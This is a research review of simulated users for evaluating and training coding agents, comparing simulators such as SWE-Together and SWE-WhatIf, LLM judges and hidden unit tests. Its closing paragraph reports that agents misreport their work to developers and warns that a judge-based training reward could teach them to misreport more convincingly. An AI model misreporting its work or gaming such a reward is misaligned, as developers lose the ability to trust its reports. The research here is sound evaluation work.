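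These results can't rank the personas because they come from single runs on 11 tasks, but one conversation shows how a vague developer could lead an agent to break working code. The agent had fixed a bug in the astronomy library Astropy by changing one line. The vague requester then asked whether the fix handled every combination properly. The agent rewrote much of the file, and 10 tests that had passed before now failed. A simulator that only releases stored requirements probably wouldn't cause this failure, because the requester's question added no requirement.

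The grading problem described earlier affects the mind changer. This simulated developer is supposed to reverse the goal, but the agent must still pass the original tests to succeed. In the Astropy task, the mind changer avoided conflicting with those tests by changing the preferred method of repair but not the intended result. That tests whether the agent can adapt to new instructions, but not whether it can drop a requirement that no longer applies.

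A persona also combines several traits, so a difference in results between two personas doesn't show which trait caused it. *SWE-Journey* (2026) has the same limitation because it groups developers by expertise, then gives each group the preferences for detail, control, stable goals and checking that are unusually common among such users in *SWE-chat*. This may produce more believable combinations of traits.

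### A lower score does not prove that the simulator is realistic

Training the simulator on real messages has produced a larger effect than any of these personas. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8b on the users' side of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. They then had it play the user in 65 Python and school mathematics tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Both scores combine the coding and mathematics tasks, so neither measures coding alone.

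Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic. UserLM-8b phrases things more like people do and varies more in how quickly it gives information, but a simulator can also lower the assistant's score by making mistakes. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the required information, while the two GPT simulators conveyed about 85% and 87%. It also added demands that were not in the task at a rate of 43.8%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o.

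About a fifth of those added demands concerned names. In one case, UserLM-8b generated a request to call the function "rabbit". A real developer who asked for that name would then use it, but the benchmark's tests don't, so an assistant that followed the instruction could fail them. Some of the 17-point drop may come from realistic difficulty and some from requests that contradict the tests, but the total doesn't show how much comes from each.

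Only a comparison with people can show which score is more accurate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues made this comparison for customer service and found that agents did worse with people than with most simulators. Their finding supports the direction of the result but can't confirm its size for programming.

### Training changes the assistant, and the simulator changes the training

So far the assistant has stayed fixed. When it learns from the simulator, small differences in the simulator's behaviour could add up over thousands of conversations. The training experiment by Suh and colleagues covered four versions of a simulated user, each with its own copy of the assistant:

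- a language model told to play a user with a given goal
- the same model, but with a real person's opening message
- the model playing a user with a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient one
- a model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat

On WildBench, the untrained assistant satisfied 51.1% of the items on the graders' checklists. The four trained copies, in the order above, satisfied 53.6%, 56.6%, 57.7% and 61.5%. Real opening messages and personas therefore recovered some but not all of the advantage of fine-tuning. Using a larger model brought a significant further gain with fine-tuning but not with role-playing.

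When people compared the two assistants directly, they preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained with the plain role-player 57.3% of the time. They were writing blog posts, stories and personal statements. Suh and colleagues chose writing partly because most people can write, while fewer can use Python. The result may not carry over to an assistant trained on code, because the tasks involved no programming and the training reward came from language models rather than hidden tests.

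They tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained on, a check that would transfer easily to code because it needs no human participants. The assistant trained with the plain role-player scored 88.5 out of 100 with that same simulator and 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 and 82.5. A large drop with an unfamiliar simulator suggests that the assistant has learned the habits of the simulator it trained with.

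The closest experiment for code is AutoInteract, which Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) published in *Aligning Autoresearch* at the end of October. They learned a set of simulated developers from *SWE-chat* and used them to turn programming tasks into conversations. They then trained the assistant on those conversations, with a reward based on running tests. To find out what the learned developers contributed, the researchers repeated the training with one fixed prompt instead.

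| Result for a model with 4 billion parameters | Before training | Learned developers | Fixed prompt | No conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest problems, single message | 36.8% | 42.8% | 39.5% | 39.4% |
| The same problems as conversations | 23.0% | 43.2% | 42.7% | 29.2% |
| SWE-Together, runs passed | 6.0% | 20.6% | 20.2% | 18.3% |
| SWE-Together, tasks passed on the average of two runs | 1.8% | 16.5% | 12.8% | 16.5% |

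Training on conversations raised the score on contest problems in conversational form from 29.2% to 43.2%. Making the simulated developers more realistic changed that score by only half a point. On SWE-Together, a benchmark of 109 tasks rebuilt from real coding sessions that also uses a simulated user, training with learned simulated developers added one successful run out of 218, and four tasks by the stricter measure of reliability. It also added 3.3 points on contest problems given in a single message, which involved no simulated user.

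This test of realism is limited because the conversations were finished before training began, and the assistant wrote only the last response. It could learn to combine requirements from several messages, but it never asked a question and received an answer. A more realistic simulated developer might matter more if the assistant were learning when to ask questions, because it would also have to learn which ones people can answer.

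### Nobody has yet tested the trained assistant on programmers

No published study appears to have trained a coding assistant on hidden unit tests with a simulated developer and then evaluated it with real programmers, though several come close.

| Training study | Simulated user in training | Reward from tests | People who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET-RL, programming task | Yes | Yes | None |
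| *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, coding tasks | Yes | Yes | None |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, in conversations written beforehand | Yes | None |
| Suh and colleagues | Yes | No | 283, on writing tasks |
| Ellis, Myers and colleagues | No | No | 18, on programming |

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests the next piece of code and learns to stop where the programmer probably has a decision to make. It learned from existing text, and a simulated programmer was used only for evaluation. In that evaluation, a small Llama model trained with this method succeeded more than twice as often as with the strongest alternative. In the study with people, participants preferred the new assistant 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often than the baseline's.

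The simulated and human results therefore agree in direction, which is encouraging for using simulators to choose between assistants. But this assistant had never trained with the simulated programmer, so it could not have learned that programmer's habits. An assistant trained on hidden tests and simulated answers could have learned them, so its score with the same simulator may overstate how much it would help a person.

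## Build the simulated developer from recorded sessions

Most of the simulated developers described so far start from a specification written for a benchmark. Two projects from 2026 start from recorded sessions instead. They replay each session by giving its task to a new coding agent, with a simulator in place of the original developer. SWE-Together keeps the developer's recorded requests and decides when to send each one. SWE-WhatIf infers the reason for each request, then writes new messages from those reasons.

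### From 11,260 sessions to 109 tasks

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, collected 11,260 sessions with coding agents, about half of them from *SWE-chat*, and filtered them in three stages:

1. Fixed rules kept sessions with several genuine user messages, code edits by the agent and a public, reasonably mature project. They removed sessions in which the human wrote most of the final change.
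2. A language model removed sessions whose main result depended on something outside the project, such as a live service or a private password.
3. An agent in an isolated container restored the project to its earlier state, found out how to run its tests, and wrote checks for the task and instructions for the simulated user.

Only 109 sessions (0.97%) became tasks. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, Huang, Du and Lan (2026) could likewise replay only 206 of 8,866 sessions from *SWE-chat*, although they also required at least three usable sessions per developer.

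The filtering favours sessions with a clear goal and a result that a program can check. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers little ambiguous, open-ended work. This gap weakens the present comparison, because a fixed specification is least accurate for developers who work out what they want as they go.

### Recorded requests that wait for a condition

In SWE-Together, the new agent gets the developer's original opening request. After each of the agent's turns, the simulator reads a summary of what the agent did and either sends a message or, by default, stays silent. When it stays silent, the agent gets a neutral instruction to continue, and the recorded request stays available for later.

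In the customer records example, the recorded developer asks where Carla went. The simulator's instructions would pair that question with a condition, such as the agent's program dropping customers without an email address. The simulated developer would then ask a new agent the question only if its program drops Carla.

A language model judges the final code against a list of weighted goals. It writes the list once per task, before any agent attempts the task, and may consult the original solution. The judge inspects the project, uses the results of the executable checks, and marks each goal as met or not. A run passes if the goals it meets add up to at least 0.85 of the total weight. If the five customer requirements had equal weights, a program that missed one would score 0.80 and fail. If keeping the records in their original order counted for only 0.1, a program that changed the order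 could still pass with 0.90.

Wu and colleagues tested seven models available in June 2026, with two runs per task. Claude Opus 4.8 passed in 63% of runs and needed 1.38 corrections per run, with a hint of doubt counted as a fifth of a correction. MiniMax-2.7 passed in 40% and needed 2.17. Across the seven models, the correlation between pass rate and corrections was −0.92. Some of this correlation is expected, because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the simulator more to correct.

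The original solutions passed only about 78% of the time on the 93 tasks where one was available. About 35% of the goals they missed concerned the process, such as explaining a change to the user, which finished code can't do. Converting a session into a list of goals evidently turns some of the conversation into requirements for the code.

Four annotators compared real sessions with replays and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is weak evidence of realism, since people also failed to spot deliberately damaged simulators in the experiment described earlier. In a later test by Kim and colleagues, a language model that compared whole sessions distinguished real from simulated users almost perfectly.

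### A model of why the developer spoke

SWE-WhatIf (November 2026) also begins with the recording, but replaces the list of messages with an intent model. An intent is one result or piece of information that the developer wanted. Each intent has criteria for satisfying it, and some have conditions under which the developer raises or drops it. Three Claude Opus 5.5 agents draft, review and revise the intent model, at a cost of about $3 per session.

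Part of an intent model for the customer session might look like this.

| Intent | Criteria | Raised when |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate customers are gone | Each address appears once, whatever its capital letters | The session opens |
| Customers without an address remain | Bob and Carla are both in the output | The output lacks a customer who has no address |

After every agent turn, the simulator uses a language model to assess the agent's work against the criteria and conditions. It then updates the state of each intent by fixed rules. Finally, a language model chooses what to raise and writes the reply, imitating the length, punctuation and politeness of the developer's recorded messages.

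The second intent starts out blocked. The model that writes the reply receives only unblocked intents, so it can't mention blank addresses too soon. Suppose the agent's program treats Bob and Carla as duplicates and prints a list without Carla. This meets the condition and unblocks the intent, so the simulated developer can ask where she went. If another agent keeps both customers, the condition is never met and the replay can end without the request.

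The condition in the table also keeps the intent blocked if an agent asks at the start what to do about blank addresses. The simulator then has no answer to give, though the real developer could probably have answered. A broader condition that the agent's question also met would solve this, but if the original agent never asked, nothing in the recording suggests one. The simulator also receives only the conversation and the agent's commands with their results, so it can't detect that Carla is missing unless her absence shows up there.

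In one real session, for example, a developer asked for a small patch to a command-line tool and then for a review. In its review, the agent suggested adding a short hint for users, and the developer asked for that too. In one replay, the new agent approved the patch without suggesting a hint, and the simulated developer never requested one. In another, the new agent did suggest the hint, and the simulated developer asked for it.

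Across 89 sessions, the intent models contain 491 intents, and 291 of them have a condition for raising them. Of the 230 conditions, 137 only require that another intent be satisfied first, as when a developer asks for a test after a feature works. These conditions set the order of requests but don't capture a discovery. Only six intents have a condition for dropping them.

### How closely the replies match

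Kim and colleagues used 89 sessions, 65 from SWE-Together and 24 from a newer release of *SWE-chat*. They compared SWE-WhatIf with SWE-Together's simulator, SWE-Interact's terse colleague, and a language model given only the developer's goals. All four ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The terse colleague couldn't inspect the project in this comparison, although it does in SWE-Interact.

Each simulator read the conversation leading up to each of 569 recorded user replies and wrote the next message. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then compared the message's content and style with the developer's reply and rated them. In a second test, each simulator wrote three consecutive replies.

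| Simulator | Single reply, overall | Single reply, content only | Three replies, content only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 26.3 | 36.6 | 42.2 |
| SWE-Interact | 35.0 | 36.3 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 49.5 | 42.7 |

The best score, 53.2 out of 100, corresponds to an average rating of about 3.1 on the judge's scale from 1 to 5, so even SWE-WhatIf often differs noticeably from the real developer. Its lead over SWE-Together on single replies comes mostly from style. When Kim and colleagues paraphrased the sessions and merged some messages, the two simulators scored almost the same (45.1 and 44.7, averaged over both tests).

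The simulator given only the goals was far behind SWE-WhatIf on the content of single replies, but almost caught up over three replies (last column). The judge of the three-reply test ignored which of the three turns a request came in. A simulator given only the goals may therefore ask for much the same things as the real developer, but at the wrong times.

### Count the developer's effort as well as the result

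To judge a whole replay, Kim and colleagues combine the agent's success with the number of messages the simulated user had to send. A language model lists what the real developer asked for, and a second one marks which of those goals the agent met. With s as the share of goals met, burden-adjusted success is:

s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If an agent meets 80% of the goals, and the real user sent 5 further messages but the simulated user sent 8, the score is 0.8 × 6/9, or 0.53. If the simulated user sent only 2, the score would be 0.8 × 6/3, or 1.6. The score can exceed 1, so it is not a percentage.

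The formula counts every message equally, whether it is one word or a page of complaints. The score also depends on how the simulator divides its requests. A simulated developer who sends four remaining requirements in one message instead of four separate ones raises the score by a factor of 5/2, although the agent did the same work. The score can be used to compare agents that face the same simulator, but not results from different simulators.

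### Test the reaction to a different agent

Kim and colleagues built a test from the agent actions that developers objected to in recorded sessions. For example, if the recorded agent committed all pending changes and the developer complained that it should have asked which ones to include, the researchers instructed one new agent to repeat that behaviour and another to ask first. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 5.5.

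If the simulated developer reacts to what the agent does, the agent that avoids the mistake should usually finish with higher burden-adjusted success, because it needs less correction. The difference should be smaller if the simulated developer follows its own plan. Each agent replayed every session twice, giving four comparisons per session, and ties counted as half a win.

With SWE-WhatIf, the agent that avoided the mistakes won 66.3% of comparisons. It came out ahead in 52 sessions, behind in 23 and level in 14. Its win rate was 55.6% with SWE-Together, 55.1% with the goals-only simulator and 50.6% with SWE-Interact, none of which was distinguishable from chance. These tests compare each simulator only with chance, so SWE-WhatIf's advantage of about 11 points over SWE-Together and the goals-only simulator is less certain than its result against chance.

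A perfect simulator might not produce 100% either. Avoiding one mistake may make little difference to a long task, and telling the agent to be careful could cause other problems. The test is still more informative than the similarity scores because it puts the simulator in situations the recording doesn't contain.

### Requests that come too early

Kim and colleagues also checked the simulated users' messages for four kinds of error. The table gives the share of each simulator's 178 replays that had at least one error of each kind.

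| Simulator | Too early | Extra work | Too passive | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| SWE-Interact | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

A request is too early if the simulator makes it before the real developer did, or bundles it with others that the developer made one at a time. Early requests are the most direct measure so far of whether requirements arrive piecemeal. Unlike the population measures, this one compares the same requirement in the recording and in the replay. A simulator that knows everything from the start has to hold information back deliberately, and early requests show where it failed to.

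A low rate isn't enough by itself, because a user who never asks for anything can't ask too early. SWE-Together has the lowest rate, but in nearly every replay it either let the agent carry on at some point where the real developer had stepped in or kept going after the developer had stopped. It also omitted requests most often. The comparison may have caused part of that passivity, since SWE-Together's simulator normally stays silent by default and here had to reply after every turn.

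SWE-WhatIf still made requests too early in a third of replays, even though its reply writer can't see blocked intents. One likely reason is that 200 of the 491 intents have no condition for raising them. Some of these belong to the opening request, but the simulator can raise the rest at any time. Some early requests may also be reasonable, because a faster agent can reach the relevant point sooner. Claude Sonnet 5.5 assigned the error labels and agreed moderately to well with one of the researchers (kappa of 0.65).

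Other studies have found the same tendency. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou and colleagues describe a real user who had problems with the voice chosen for a speech program and, in turn 7, asked for a Mexican voice that spoke a little faster. In the replay, the simulated user named a specific Mexican voice and a faster speed in turn 3. The request was accurate, but the simulated user had not tried anything else first, so it had not had the problems that led the real user to ask.

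Gul and colleagues found that real users revealed 56% of the task in their first message, on average, while two models prompted to play users revealed much more. One of the two was GPT-5.6 Luna. Every simulator in the table above used that same model, so the large differences between the simulators come from their instructions and bookkeeping.

A simulated developer with a complete summary can also ask for too little. The one used by Huang and colleagues has a summary of everything the real developer asked for, and follows up only if it finds a requirement that the agent hasn't met. Depending on the models involved, it asked for nothing after the opening request in 63% to 89% of replays. Good agents may have needed little correction, but a simulated developer that follows up so rarely gives an agent little practice with requirements that arrive late.

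### The best agent depends on how people specify their work

Kim and colleagues then used SWE-WhatIf to compare five models on 58 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average burden-adjusted success (81.6, with scores multiplied by 100), followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 (78.0) and GPT-6 Sol (77.2). The ranking changed when the researchers split the tasks by how the developer had specified them.

| Tasks | GPT-6 Sol | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
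|---|---|---|---|
| No requests that depend on a situation (35) | 86.3 | 79.4 | 70.6 |
| At least one such request (23) | 63.2 | 85.0 | 89.2 |
| Detailed opening request (26) | 78.1 | 70.5 | 65.8 |
| Brief opening request (32) | 76.4 | 90.7 | 87.9 |

An opening request counts as detailed if it states more than two of the criteria. With detailed openings, the models met similar shares of the goals, and GPT-6 Sol scored higher mainly because it needed fewer messages. With brief openings, the Claude models met more of the goals. A benchmark that gives the full specification at the start could therefore favour a different model than one that adds requirements later.

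These results come from one replay per task, without uncertainty intervals, and the groups may differ in difficulty as well as in how developers specified the work. But the reversal is large, with Sonnet scoring about 16 points lower than GPT-6 Sol on tasks without situation-dependent requests and 26 points higher on tasks with them. Most of the vague and clear developers in the previous section's experiments changed the scores by much less.

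The overall ranking also agreed better than SWE-Together's with Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' coding sessions. The agreement scores were 0.80 and 0.60, where 1 means an identical order. With only five models, that difference is a single pair in the wrong order.

### Sixteen people meet their own simulators

Few simulators are judged by the people they imitate. Kim and colleagues recruited 16 users of coding agents, only four of them software engineers, and built a simulator from one of each person's sessions. Three agents then replayed part of the session for up to three turns each. Participants read the replays without knowing which agent had produced each one.

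They marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly so and 13% as not like them. Thirteen of the 16 agreed that the simulator asked for things and reacted as they would. Five found it more formal or wordier than themselves, and three objected that it kept insisting on something they would have let go. One simulated user kept demanding a live test after the agent explained that it had no network access.

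Participants ranked the three agents before and after reading the replays. Of the 16 participants, 14 changed their ranking and 10 changed their first choice. If the second ranking had nothing to do with the first, about 13 would change their ranking and about 11 their first choice, since three agents can be ranked in six orders. The participants' expectations were evidently a poor guide to what they preferred in the replays. The study did not test whether three turns are enough to identify the better agent for a person's work.

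Most participants learned something they could use. Twelve concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session, and four planned to change how they steer agents, for example by giving context earlier.

### A hidden specification remains

In the formal model used earlier, a realistic specification changes with what the assistant shows: Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, aₜ, eₜ). SWE-WhatIf implements a restricted version of F. The agent's work determines which intents are active, but they all come from a list that a language model compiled after the session ended, so the simulated developer can discover only what the real one discovered. If a new agent's output shows that Ann's latest record has no phone number, and the recorded developer never noticed this, the simulated developer won't ask for the records to be merged.

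Even changes that appear in the recorded session can be missing from the simulated developer. SWE-WhatIf keeps both requests as separate intents when new information makes a developer replace one with the other, but when the developer refines a request without learning anything new, the drafting agent writes the final version into the criteria. The simulator may then judge a first attempt by a preference that the real developer formed two messages later.

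Another problem is that Kim and colleagues assume users accepted every result they didn't object to. The customer developer never noticed that Ann's record from 2021 was still there, so an intent model built from that session would treat the mistake as acceptable, and an agent that avoided it would get no credit.

The 89 sessions are also unusual because the adaptation test requires each one to contain pushback. The median session has six user messages, compared with three in the editor sessions described earlier. The error rates therefore come from longer, more troubled sessions and may not hold for the many short ones where the first answer was good enough.

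Neither simulator can edit the code, although real developers do. *SWE-Touch* measured how coding agents perform when users edit the code, and found drops of up to 16.5 points. The edits caused the drops, rather than the messages that came with them, so an agent tested only through messages may look more robust than it is.

### What unit tests do better

Without a fixed specification, the evaluation loses most of the certainty of hidden unit tests, because a language model decides whether the agent in a replay succeeded, and its decisions are less dependable. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) provide the best available measurement of how dependable such decisions are in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*. They had an agent write weighted criteria for each of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, had a language model score 7,291 code submissions against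 those criteria, and compared the scores with the test results.

When one attempt at a task passed and another failed, the passing one scored higher on the criteria about 83% of the time. But 17.9% of the failing attempts scored at least as high as the average passing one. Rewriting the criteria for the same task changed the score of the same code by 0.11 on average, enough to move a score of 0.90 below SWE-Together's threshold. SWE-Together at least uses the same fixed list of criteria for all agents. Its judge can also inspect the project and use test results, which the judge that Gerek and colleagues studied could not, so it is probably more accurate.

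Some disagreements come from faulty tests. OpenAI's audit found a SWE-bench Verified task whose description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but whose tests come from a repair that fixed three. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which supplied a third of SWE-Interact's tasks, are broken. Some of its tests reject correct code, and others accept incomplete repairs. Language-model judges have similar faults. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents (2026)* examined cases in which code passed the tests but scored poorly on written criteria. It found that 54% of the failed criteria were useful, often because they caught a missed root cause or unusual case. The other 46% had little value, for instance because they demanded too much.

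A judge can handle changing requirements, which a single set of tests cannot. The goal lists in SWE-WhatIf follow the developer's most recent instructions, and the judge can skip a goal that applies only to a different approach. This flexibility is useful for comparing agents but makes the judge risky as a training reward. For results that the code can't show, such as a program run elsewhere, the judge may accept the agent's own report if nothing contradicts it. Tang and colleagues found that agents already misreport their work to real developers, and training on such a reward could teach them to do it more convincingly.
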